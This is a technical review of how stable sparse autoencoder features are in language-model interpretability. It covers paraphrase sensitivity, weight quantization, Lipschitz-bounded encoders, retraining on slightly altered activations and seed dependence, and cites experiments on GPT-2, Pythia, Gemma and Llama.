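A feature that stops being active whenever someone rewords the text is hard to use as a label for what the text means. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured *feature sensitivity*, the chance that a feature active on one text is still active on a paraphrase of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that each kept the original meaning.

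For each text, they averaged the layer 8 activations of GPT-2 small over all its tokens, up to 64, and read the average with a TopK SAE. They called a feature rare if it fired on 0.5% to 5% of activations, and common if it fired on at least half.

To find out what affects sensitivity, they trained SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Increasing k had by far the larger effect:

| Setting | Values | Average sensitivity of rare features |
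|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 64.5%, 59.1%, 49.7% |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5%, 58.9%, 57.0% |

A larger k lowers the cutoff to a range where scores are closer together. As k increased, the share of texts where the scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 27% and then 54%. Reconstruction also improved, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone will tend to give a less stable active set.

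Huang and colleagues describe the loss of sensitivity as concentrated in rare features, but their figures don't clearly show this. They compared an SAE with 3,072 features and k = 32 to one with 12,288 features and k = 128. Sensitivity was 6.5 points lower in the larger SAE for rare features, 6.6 points lower for features of medium frequency and 4.2 points lower for common ones. The common group contained only 24 features in the larger SAE. The averages also leave out nearly three-quarters of the features that ever fired, because those fired on less than 0.5% of activations.

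The absolute levels are uncertain too. For the larger SAE, the researchers report a rare-feature sensitivity of 58.5% in their main comparison and 45.4% in another table, which they say uses the same procedure. That difference is almost as large as the effect of k. The SAE was also trained on single-token activations but tested on averages over tokens, so an alarm that reads one token at a time might lose features at a different rate.

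The link between margins and dropouts is better supported. Huang and colleagues sorted features by how far their scores lay above the cutoff on the original text. In the eighth of cases closest to the cutoff, 94% of features dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the eighth furthest from it. The 94% figure may overstate the loss of active features. The groups contain almost exactly 128 features for each pair of texts, so they seem to include features in the top 128 with negative scores, which the SAE sets to zero anyway. The same trend appeared in a check on a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B that included only features active on the original text. In that check, 62% of the features nearest their thresholds dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those furthest away.

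The trend also held across seven layers of GPT-2. When one feature that dropped out and one that survived are picked at random, the one that dropped out has the smaller margin 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Some features respond to particular words or sentence structures and should stop firing when a paraphrase removes them, so a feature that drops out has not necessarily failed. The researchers acknowledge this and treat sensitivity as a test of reliability rather than of meaning.

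They also tried to fix the problem during training by adding a penalty to the loss. For each feature active on the original text, the penalty compares the feature's score on the paraphrase with a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The loss increases unless the feature's score is at least 0.01 above that average. On the texts used to tune the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 58.5% to 70.7%. On new texts it rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

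A more direct repair, which widened the gap at the cutoff for every input, made things worse. It halved the share of texts with a gap under 0.01, but reconstruction error quadrupled and the sensitivity of rare features fell to 42.8%.

Much of the successful repair's effect may come from features firing more readily on any text. With the added penalty, the rate at which rare features stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the rate at which they were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. The difference between the two rates barely changed. The repair also had little effect on other models, adding 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and subtracting 0.8 for Gemma 2 9B.

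Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied features that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* and found, more reassuringly, that SAE features were insensitive to small variations in the prompt. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding because the tests differ. A feature chosen for how well it separates two kinds of question is likely to fire strongly and have a large margin, and it can still separate them if its strength changes. Huang and colleagues tested whichever rare features happened to be active, including many that only narrowly qualified as active, and counted every one that dropped out. Their paraphrases also changed both the words and the sentence structure.

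### Compressed model weights

Activations also change when engineers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, a common step before deployment. An SAE trained on the original model may then read activations from the compressed one. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through the original and compressed versions of two models and read both sets of activations with the same SAE, so that only the model's weights differed.

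Duan calculated the correlation between each feature's strengths in the two versions across all tokens. As in Yeung's tests, a feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, and only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens counted. As a control, Duan compared the original Pythia model with itself, and every feature had a correlation of 1.

The table compares survival with the change in *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better.

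| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M, change in perplexity | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features did not survive. Duan repeated the test with more context per token, and this time the 6-bit model also had lower perplexity than the original, by 3.5%, although only about half of its features had survived.

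A weakness of the Gemma comparison is that the model appears not to have been running under normal conditions. In the pipeline that Duan used for the features, the uncompressed Gemma model had a perplexity of 459, while Pythia-70M, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, had 68. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two models split text into tokens differently and had different amounts of context, but a much larger model should not do so much worse. The Pythia results show the same pattern less strikingly. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by 2.3% and 14% of features failed to survive.

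An unchanged perplexity also doesn't mean that a model's output is unchanged. Perplexity is an average over many tokens, so better predictions for some can offset worse predictions for others. At 7 bits, Gemma's scores for possible next tokens changed by 0.58 on average. So the experiment shows that perplexity is a poor check on features, but it doesn't show that features change when the network's output stays the same.

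Most features that failed were degraded rather than lost. At 6 bits, no Gemma feature had a correlation below 0.5, and only 1% of Pythia features did. The survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features would survive at a threshold of 0.8, and 44% at 0.95.

Weak features suffered most. Duan sorted features by the highest strength each reached in the original model. At 6 bits, 5% of the weakest quarter of Gemma's features survived, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter. For Pythia the figures were 13% and 96%. A simple model of noise explains why. If a feature's strength has standard deviation σ and compression adds independent noise with standard deviation τ, the correlation is

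1 / √(1 + τ²/σ²)

This drops below 0.9 once the noise is about half as large as the feature's variation. The same amount of noise can therefore distort a weak feature while barely changing a strong one.

After allowing for strength, Duan found that rarer features survived somewhat better in this test. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' focus on rare features, but a correlation depends mostly on the tokens where a feature fires strongly, while sensitivity counts every dropout equally, even if the feature was barely active.

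The same features tended to fail under a different kind of compression. Duan set the smallest weights to zero until perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit model. The sets of features that failed under the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma.

The choice of layer mattered far more. At layer 2 of Pythia-70M, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit compression, compared with 62.4% at layer 4, so a survival rate measured at one layer doesn't represent the whole model. The difference may arise because errors from rounded weights build up from layer to layer.

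### A bound on how far the code can move

A different approach is to train an SAE for which nearby activations always have similar codes. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose this objective for an activation h, leaving out the decoder's offset:

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i |z_i| + λ₂‖z‖²

D is the matrix of decoder vectors and z is the code. The middle term is an L1 penalty with a separate weight w_i for each feature. The last term provides stability by penalizing the squared length of the code.

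Suppose two activations differ by δ, and the codes that minimize the objective for them differ by Δ. The conditions for a minimum imply that

‖DΔ‖² + 2λ₂‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖δ‖ × ‖DΔ‖

The L1 penalty drops out because it can only bring the two codes closer together. Whatever the value of ‖DΔ‖, the quantity ‖δ‖ × ‖DΔ‖ − ‖DΔ‖² is never more than ‖δ‖²/4. So 2λ₂‖Δ‖² is at most ‖δ‖²/4, which gives

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ / (2√(2λ₂))

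A limit of this form, in which the output moves by at most a fixed multiple of the input's movement, is a *Lipschitz bound*. A larger λ₂ makes the multiple smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues used λ₂ = 0.0001, which gives a multiple of about 35. They scaled every activation to length 1, so a 1% change could move the best code by up to 0.35. That limit is loose, but TopK has none, because two activations on either side of a tie can be arbitrarily close and still have codes that differ by about 1.4 times the cutoff.

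The bound applies to the best possible code, and finding that code requires solving a separate minimization for each activation. A trained SAE approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. The SAE's code moves by at most ‖δ‖ times the largest factor by which W_enc can stretch a vector. Every ReLU encoder has such a bound, whether or not it was trained with the λ₂ term. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this term makes the target easier for a simple encoder to learn. Their experiments measured reconstruction, unused features and dictionary redundancy, but not how the trained encoder responds to changed activations.

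The bound also doesn't keep the active set fixed. A feature's strength can fall smoothly to zero or rise smoothly from it, so features can still leave and enter the set, but their strengths can't jump by a large amount when they do.

The new SAE is more stable but less accurate. With about 32 active features on Pythia-70M, it explained 72% of the variance in the activations, compared with 76% for TopK. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new SAE explained 20% and TopK 51%, and with about 128 active features these figures rose to 47% and 66%. Fewer of the new SAE's features on Llama were dead, at 39% compared with 80% for TopK at the larger code size. But the researchers trained the TopK SAEs without the usual extra loss term for reviving dead features, which probably made that comparison more favorable to their own method. Increasing λ₂ tightens the bound, but if λ₂ is too large relative to λ₁, the penalty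 spreads each activation over many weakly active features, and the code is no longer sparse enough to interpret.

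## Retraining a sparse autoencoder on almost identical activations

A stable encoder keeps a trained SAE's readings from changing abruptly, but training on slightly changed activations can still produce a different SAE. When Yeung rounded activations to half precision, a fixed SAE read them almost perfectly, but a retrained one recovered only 60.6% of the original features. Yeung then made the changes smaller and smaller to see when retraining would recover the original features.

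### The refit test in detail

Yeung ran 20 million tokens of web text through GPT-2 small and stored the residual-stream activations at layer 6 as 32-bit numbers. With 768 numbers per token, the store holds about 15 billion numbers. Each test used a slightly altered copy of this store:

1. Train a reference SAE on the original store. It is a TopK SAE with 12,288 features and k = 32, and training takes 8,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each.
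2. Train a second SAE on the altered copy with the same seed, so that it starts from the same weights and receives the same tokens in the same order.
3. Run both SAEs on 500,000 new tokens with unaltered activations.
4. Count the reference features (those firing on more than 0.1% of these tokens) whose strengths correlate above 0.9 with some feature in the second SAE.

In the reference SAE, 4,860 features fire often enough to count. In step 3, both SAEs receive the same unaltered activations, so any difference between them must come from training.

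### Shrinking the change barely helps

In most tests, Yeung added random noise to every stored number. The table gives the size of each change as a fraction of the size of the data, with both measured as the length of one long vector. For the last three rows, Yeung changed only some of the numbers, each by the smallest step the 32-bit format allows.

| Change | Relative size | Mean correlation, fixed SAE | Features retained after retraining |
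|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Noise | 10⁻² | 0.99855 | 51.2% |
| Noise | 10⁻³ | 0.99985 | 59.0% |
| Half-precision rounding | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| Noise | 10⁻⁴ | 0.99999 | 60.6% |
| Noise | 10⁻⁵ | 1.00000 | 61.8% |
| Noise | 10⁻⁶ | 1.00000 | 63.5% |
| Noise | 10⁻⁷ | 1.00000 | 66.0% |
| Smallest step, 15,335 numbers | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.00000 | 70.5% |
| Smallest step, 77 numbers | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00000 | 69.9% |
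| Smallest step, 1 number | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00000 | 99.98% |

Making the noise a thousand times smaller, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷, raised the retained share by only 5.4 percentage points. Most rows come from a single run, but when Yeung repeated two experiments with fresh random changes, the results moved by at most 1.1 points. As the change shrinks, the retained share seems to stay near 70% rather than gradually approach 100%, and it jumps to 100% when the data are identical.

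Larger changes have larger effects. With a crude 4-bit format, which had a relative error of about 0.46, retraining retained only 15.6% of features. The effect was intermediate when Yeung ran GPT-2 itself in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that some teams use to save memory, and stored the resulting activations at full precision. Retraining then retained 51.2% of features.

The strict correlation threshold explains only part of the losses. Yeung sampled 300 reference features, removed each one's contribution from GPT-2's activations, and recorded how the predictions changed. Removing the best match instead had nearly the same effect for 68.0% of the sample when the SAE was retrained on half-precision activations, and for 79.7% when it was retrained after 15,335 numbers were changed by the smallest step. These shares are slightly higher than those from the correlation test on the same sample (63.7%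 and 73.0%), but many features still have no equivalent.

### The single changed number

The last row of the table looks like an exception. After a change to one number in 15 billion, all but one of the 4,860 features survived (99.98%). This does not necessarily mean that the change was small enough to keep the features stable.

In the table, the relative size of the change to the single number is slightly larger than that of the changes to all 77 numbers together. The smallest possible step is larger for larger numbers, so the single altered number must have been a large one. Size therefore does not explain the difference in outcome, which is probably due to timing.

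Training reads the store about 1.6 times, so it used the altered number twice, at steps 112 and 4,970. The first use changed the SAE's weights for only a few steps. From step 130 until the second use, the weights were identical to the reference SAE's at every point where Yeung logged them. The lasting difference therefore probably came from step 4,970, when training was more than half finished.

Yeung tested the effect of timing by adding noise of relative size 10⁻⁷ to only one batch of 4,096 tokens.

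| Batch with noise | Features retained |
|---|---|
| First batch only | 64.7% |
| Step 4,000 only | 99.9% |
| Step 6,000 only | 100% |
| Every batch | 66.0% |

Noise in the first batch alone did as much damage as noise in every batch. Yeung concludes that this run settled its features early. The evidence comes from one seed, with no tests between the first batch and step 4,000. The first batch also sets the starting value of the decoder's offset, so some of the noise's effect may come from a changed starting point rather than from training.

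Timing can also explain why 77 altered numbers did much more damage than one. If they were spread evenly through the store, about 16 would have entered training in the first 1,000 steps. Any one of them might have had no effect, because the training arithmetic is rounded. When Yeung tried 200 single-number changes in the first batch, only 58% altered any weight after one step.

The altered number behind the 99.98% had no lasting effect until late in the run, so the result doesn't show that SAE training is robust to one altered number in general. Yeung had planned to test an altered number in the first batch, but rounding erased the change, so the effect of an early change that survives rounding is unknown.

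### How training can amplify a tiny difference

A model with a single weight x shows how this kind of amplification can work. Let the loss be

f(x) = (x² − 1)² / 4

The loss is zero at x = 1 and at x = −1, and between these two valleys is a hump that peaks at x = 0. The slope is x³ − x. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves x a short distance downhill. With a step size of 0.1, each step gives

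x_new = x − 0.1(x³ − x) = 1.1x − 0.1x³

Near the top of the hump, x³ is negligible, so each step multiplies x by about 1.1. Suppose one run starts at +10⁻⁷ and another at −10⁻⁷. After 100 steps they are at about +0.0014 and −0.0014. By step 200 they are within 0.001 of +1 and −1. The gap has grown from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 2, although both runs followed the same rule and ended with a loss of almost zero.

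Starting ten times closer to the top delays the split by only

ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24 steps

The size of the initial difference therefore affects when the runs separate, but not whether they do. The timing of a change matters much more than its size. Once a run is near +1, each step shrinks a small displacement by about a fifth, so a change of 10⁻⁷ soon disappears.

Yeung's results have the same general pattern. The size of a tiny change hardly mattered, late changes did little, and the retrained SAE matched the original on reconstruction error, the usual measure. Both left 13.55% of the variance in the activations unexplained but shared only 60.6% of their features, so a researcher who checked only the reconstruction error would have missed the change in the dictionary.

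The toy model is an illustration, not a proof about SAEs. It has one weight and starts almost exactly on the dividing line, whereas the SAE has nearly 19 million weights and nobody has mapped its loss. The speed of separation also differs: the gap in the toy model grows exponentially at first, but when Yeung changed the first batch, the distance between the altered runs and the reference grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

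The TopK rule may be one reason that tiny changes can lead SAE training to different results. When a tiny change swaps two features at the cutoff, the main part of the loss updates the newly active feature but not the other, which makes the active one more likely to be selected for similar tokens later. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, and it can't fully explain the sensitivity, because Yeung also found it in JumpReLU SAEs, where features don't compete for a fixed number of places. In those SAEs, 26.4% of features survived rounding to half precision, barely more than the roughly 24% that survived a new seed.

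### Amplification in other networks

Researchers had seen the same kind of amplification in ordinary neural networks. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports that changing one weight in a network's first layer by the smallest possible amount before training made the final networks vary about as much as other sources of randomness in training did.

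*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) reports something similar in small networks trained to have visibly separate modules. The training method penalizes long connections and swaps neurons when that shortens them. For a network learning to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59, they added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ to the initial weights. The modules stayed mostly in the same positions, but the final network was quite different between its second layer and its output.

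Liu and colleagues conjecture that training has many branching points where a small change can lead to a different solution. They also note that all the solutions had a similar tree-like structure, so the detailed wiring changed more than the overall organization. They judged the differences between solutions by eye from diagrams. The swapping step may have contributed to these differences, because a small change in the weights can decide whether two neurons swap.

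In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier, copied it, slightly altered one copy, and then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. They compared the final networks by measuring how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A large rise means that the networks ended in separate low-loss regions.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies diverge. When Kwok and colleagues made equally small changes only 0.5% of the way through training, the rise was much smaller. Reordering the neurons to align the two networks didn't remove the rise, which suggests that the networks' solutions differed in more than the order of their neurons.

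Kwok and colleagues also found that, contrary to the simplest theory, the differences did not grow exponentially. Their evidence supports early amplification in general, but the toy model's steady 10% growth per step is unrealistic.

### What a new seed changes

How serious a 39.4% loss is depends partly on how much the features change when an SAE is retrained on identical activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed for the initial weights.

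"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

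The share depends strongly on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and larger values of k, and more overlap after longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports a large effect of dictionary size: 91.8% of features had matches across seeds in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% did in a dictionary of 32,768. (The larger SAE also used k = 64 instead of 32, which may account for part of the drop.)

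The encoder also affects stability. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do, even at the same sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* confirms this on GPT-2 small and shows the tradeoff that comes with the extra stability. In the table, a feature is unstable if it has a match in at most 5% of the other runs and stable if it has a match in at least 95%.

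| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

In the same study, longer training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many separate local minima of the SAE loss. The toy model can end at either +1 or −1 for the same reason. A new seed starts training from a different point, whereas a tiny change to the activations keeps the same starting point and perturbs training slightly, so it makes sense that a new seed changes more features.

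### Comparing the two kinds of result

The 60.6% that survived rounding and the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found across seeds were measured differently. The first is based on correlated strengths among frequently active features on GPT-2 small, and the second on similar weights among all features on Llama 3 8B. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that rounding does about half as much damage as changing the seed.

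Yeung applied a rule close to Paulo and Belrose's to the GPT-2 SAEs and found that 30.6% of features reappeared after retraining with a new seed. The similarity to 30% is a coincidence, since Paulo and Belrose's own GPT-2 SAEs shared about twice as many features. Yeung can't tell whether dictionary size, training length or the remaining difference in the rules explains the gap.

Yeung's study allows a fair comparison because it uses the same rule for both changes, which gives 60.6% for rounding and 23.0% for a new seed. The new seed also changed the order of the tokens, but changing only the initial weights gave 23.3%, so the token order made no detectable difference. The ranking also holds when Yeung compares weights instead of strengths, with matched features having an average similarity of 0.82 after rounding and 0.58 after a new seed.

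However, both figures depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.9, 59.4% of features survive a new seed, almost the same share as survives rounding at 0.9.

### Why neither test is enough

Yeung interprets both tests cautiously. Testing with a fixed SAE can miss changes that appear in retraining. Under one 6-bit storage format, 99.9% of features kept a correlation above 0.9 when a fixed SAE read the activations, but retraining retained only 38.0%. The same fixed-SAE result can also accompany different retraining results in different models. With one 8-bit format, the mean correlation was 0.9992 for both GPT-2 and layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, yet retraining retained 54% of features for GPT-2 and 38% for Pythia.

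In the refit test, rounding produces a loss of 39.4 percentage points, but a change about 100 million times smaller already produces a loss of 29.5 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to reflect how sensitive this training process is to tiny changes. Without the experiments on those changes, a researcher would probably attribute the whole loss to rounding. Yeung warns against subtracting one number from the other, because the two effects may not be additive.

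The proposed solution is to calibrate the refit test separately for each model and layer:

1. Run the no-change control. Its score is the *ceiling*, which is 100% if the computation is exactly repeatable.
2. Retrain on the original data with at least two new seeds. The average agreement between seeds gives a *floor*.
3. Retrain after changing one stored number in a million by the smallest possible step. This shows how much agreement an almost nonexistent change costs.
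4. Retrain on the data of interest and divide the result by the floor.

The first three steps add four training runs. For half-precision activations, the ratio is 60.6/23.0 = 2.63, so rounding to half precision changes fewer features than a new seed does. For the crude 4-bit format, the ratio is 15.6/23.0 = 0.68, so it changes more features than a new seed does. This is because a few of the 768 dimensions have very large values, and a scale wide enough for them leaves too few levels for the rest. When Yeung rescaled each dimension first, the 4-bit format retained 38.0% of features.

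The ratio is not a fixed property of rounding either, because it falls as training gets longer.

| Tokens seen in training | Retained with a new seed | Retained after rounding, same seed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 23.0% | 60.6% | 2.63 |
| 98 million | 33.3% | 49.2% | 1.47 |
| 328 million | 42.3% | 50.6% | 1.20 |

With more training, SAEs from different seeds agree more, while SAEs from the same seed agree less after the activations are rounded than they did in the shortest run. A shared starting point seems to preserve some agreement at first, but this advantage shrinks as training continues. Google's Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, far more than any of the SAEs compared here. It is unknown whether rounding would still matter less than a new seed at that scale.

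### Agreement that comes from a shared start

A shared seed raises agreement, so a high score in a refit test doesn't necessarily mean that the activations determine the features. For example, Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers find matching features in neighboring layers.

The same issue affects how to interpret the results of *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026). The paper compares SAEs trained on a language model before and after pruning, which sets some of the model's weights to zero. Two features matched if each was the other's nearest neighbor and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In one case, pruning 20% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B raised its perplexity from 64 to 286, yet 84% of features had a match. Fewer than 4% had a match when the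 SAEs were trained on the unpruned model with different seeds.

Borobia and colleagues say the gap between these figures confirms that their comparison measures the effects of pruning. But it could also mean that many features had barely moved from a shared random start. The researchers used seed 0 as the reference and trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens. They also found that rarely active features survived pruning best. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of its weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that pruning spares specialized features, but rare features also receive the fewest updates in training and so have the least chance to move from their starting points. Comparing SAEs of the original and pruned models across different seeds would help separate the two explanations.

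Yeung found that an SAE trained on full-precision activations shared 24.5% of its features with an SAE trained on 8-bit activations with a different seed. Two SAEs trained on full-precision activations with different seeds shared about the same proportion, 23.0%. So once the seed differs, this small change to the activations causes no noticeable further loss of shared features.

### Which features survive

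On average, 60.6% of features survived rounding, but the rate was much higher for the 774 features that Yeung found in both SAEs trained with other seeds. Of these, 95.7% survived, compared with 54.0% of the rest. When the change was noise of relative size 10⁻⁷ instead of rounding, 96.4% of the 774 survived. A feature that reappears with new seeds is therefore very likely to survive a tiny change to the activations as well.

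A single SAE gives some indication of which features will reappear after retraining. Of the eight measurements Yeung tried, the best predictor was a feature's margin above the highest score that misses the TopK cutoff, although average strength did nearly as well. About 73% of the time, a feature that reappeared with both new seeds had a larger margin than one that did not. The features most likely to survive retraining therefore tend to be the ones a fixed SAE detects most reliably.

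A feature may disappear because the new SAE divides the same information differently, representing it with a few features instead of one. To test this, Yeung tried to reconstruct each lost feature's activation strengths from the four features in the new SAE that correlated best with it. This worked for only 14% of the features lost after rounding the activations, and for about the same share of those lost after changing the seed. Small changes to the activations and new seeds therefore seem to cause the same kind of loss, though new seeds cause more of it.

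## Why features change between runs, and when they should not

Retraining an SAE loses features even when the activations barely change or do not change at all. It is tempting to conclude that a feature that fails to return was never in the model, and that the first training run invented it. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. If a model uses a feature, the feature's direction leaves a trace in the activations.
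2. Every well-trained SAE learns all the directions that leave such a trace.
3. If an SAE has learned a direction, one of its decoder vectors matches it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The first premise is reasonable for features that are directions, though some concepts may have a more complicated shape. The other two are much weaker, because an SAE can recover everything in a region of activation space without having any matching vectors there, and it can miss features that are present in the data.

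### A plane without preferred directions

Suppose part of a layer's activity varies within a plane and spreads evenly in all directions. Three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart are enough to describe it, because every point in the plane is a sum of nonnegative multiples of two neighboring vectors.

A second run might learn the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Each new vector then lies halfway between two old ones, so its cosine similarity with its best match is cos 60° = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the three features counts as matched. But both dictionaries can rebuild every point exactly, with two active features and the same total strength on average. Both runs have recovered the plane perfectly, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either dictionary.

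The ambiguity disappears if the data have preferred directions. If every point lay on one of three rays 120 degrees apart, vectors along the rays would rebuild each point with one feature, at a strength equal to the point's distance from the origin. The rotated vectors would need two features and twice the total strength. Any objective that rewards sparsity would favor the vectors along the rays.

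Whether features count as reproduced also depends on the matching rule. The rotated vectors point exactly opposite to the old ones, so a study that ignores the sign of the cosine would report three perfect matches. If the sign counts and the rotation is random, the cosine falls below 0.7 only for rotations between about 46 and 74 degrees, which happens 24% of the time. In the other 76% of cases, all three features count as reproduced, although the data did not determine any of them. A match therefore doesn't prove that the data fixed a feature's direction, and two runs can find the same structure without their features matching.

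### Ninety-six runs on the same activations

Real dictionaries have thousands of features in hundreds of dimensions, so only experiments can show whether something similar happens there. The most thorough evidence comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. All 96 received the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers estimated the *reappearance probability*:

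p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a matching decoder vector) / 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the features in the dictionary were stable (0.95 or above), 10% were unstable (0.05 or below), and the remaining 38% fell in between.

The least stable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the most stable on 0.44%. A language model wrote explanations of the features. It tended to describe the least stable ones by spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", and more often described the most stable ones by phrase or meaning, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for the least stable features and 11% of those for the most stable.

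To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, the researchers set the strengths of randomly chosen features of each kind to zero. They measured how much worse the reconstruction became, then put it back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage on both measures.

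Rarity alone can't explain this gap, because at the average frequencies, removing four unstable features eliminates about 1.6 times as many firings as removing one stable feature. Unstable features also tend to fire more weakly. Both measures are averages over all tokens, so a feature for insecure code might have almost no average effect but still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires.

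Unstable features are not pure noise, because they occupy a recognizable region in every run even though the individual vectors in it change. The researchers took the directions along which one SAE's unstable decoder vectors vary most and found that these directions described another SAE's unstable vectors almost as well. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors in one SAE also did about equally well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7. (F1 combines the share of unstable features that a classifier finds with the share of features it labels unstable that really are. Calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2.)

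This region has many more dimensions than a plane. The researchers estimated that the vectors for unstable features effectively spread over 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. A region of 450 to 500 dimensions can contain a huge variety of dictionaries. Even a randomly chosen region of that size would capture about 60% of an average vector's squared length, so overlap between such regions is weaker evidence of shared structure than overlap between planes.

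### Real features that fail to return

The researchers also built synthetic data to test whether features known to exist can fail to reappear between runs. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 true features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly in nearly every run. The features they learned in place of the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

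All 20 features in the plane generated the data, yet the SAEs did not reliably find them. A feature can therefore be present in the data even if it does not reappear in another run.

However, rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. Twenty vectors spread evenly around a plane are 18 degrees apart, so any rotation would leave every vector with a match with cosine similarity above 0.98. A single randomly directed vector per run would give a probability of 0.25, since directions within the threshold cover about 91 of the 360 degrees. The SAEs must therefore have left much of the plane uncovered or mixed its features with others.

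A follow-up recovered some of the missing features. The researchers picked out activations where only one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contributions of the other active features, and ran k-means on what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's decoder vectors were, so the data contained evidence of these directions even though the SAE had not learned them. The method requires knowing how many true features lie in the plane, which nobody knows for a language model.

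As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically generated explanations of features could still score highly. The stability in the trained model therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, and a high-scoring explanation of a feature is not evidence that the feature will reappear in another run.

### Predicting stability from one run

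Few researchers have the resources for 96 training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether statistics from one run can predict which features will reappear in others. The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of k, so a feature counts as stable if it has a match in both other runs. The table gives the results after a billion tokens.

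| k | Features that fire often enough to analyze | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At k = 256, 69% of the features never fired, but that explains only part of the drop. Only about 16% of the features that did fire were stable.

Labels based on two comparisons are coarse. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.7 has a 49% chance of matching in both runs, a 42% chance of matching in only one and a 9% chance of matching in neither. The classifier excludes features that matched in only one run, so its predictions concern the clearer cases.

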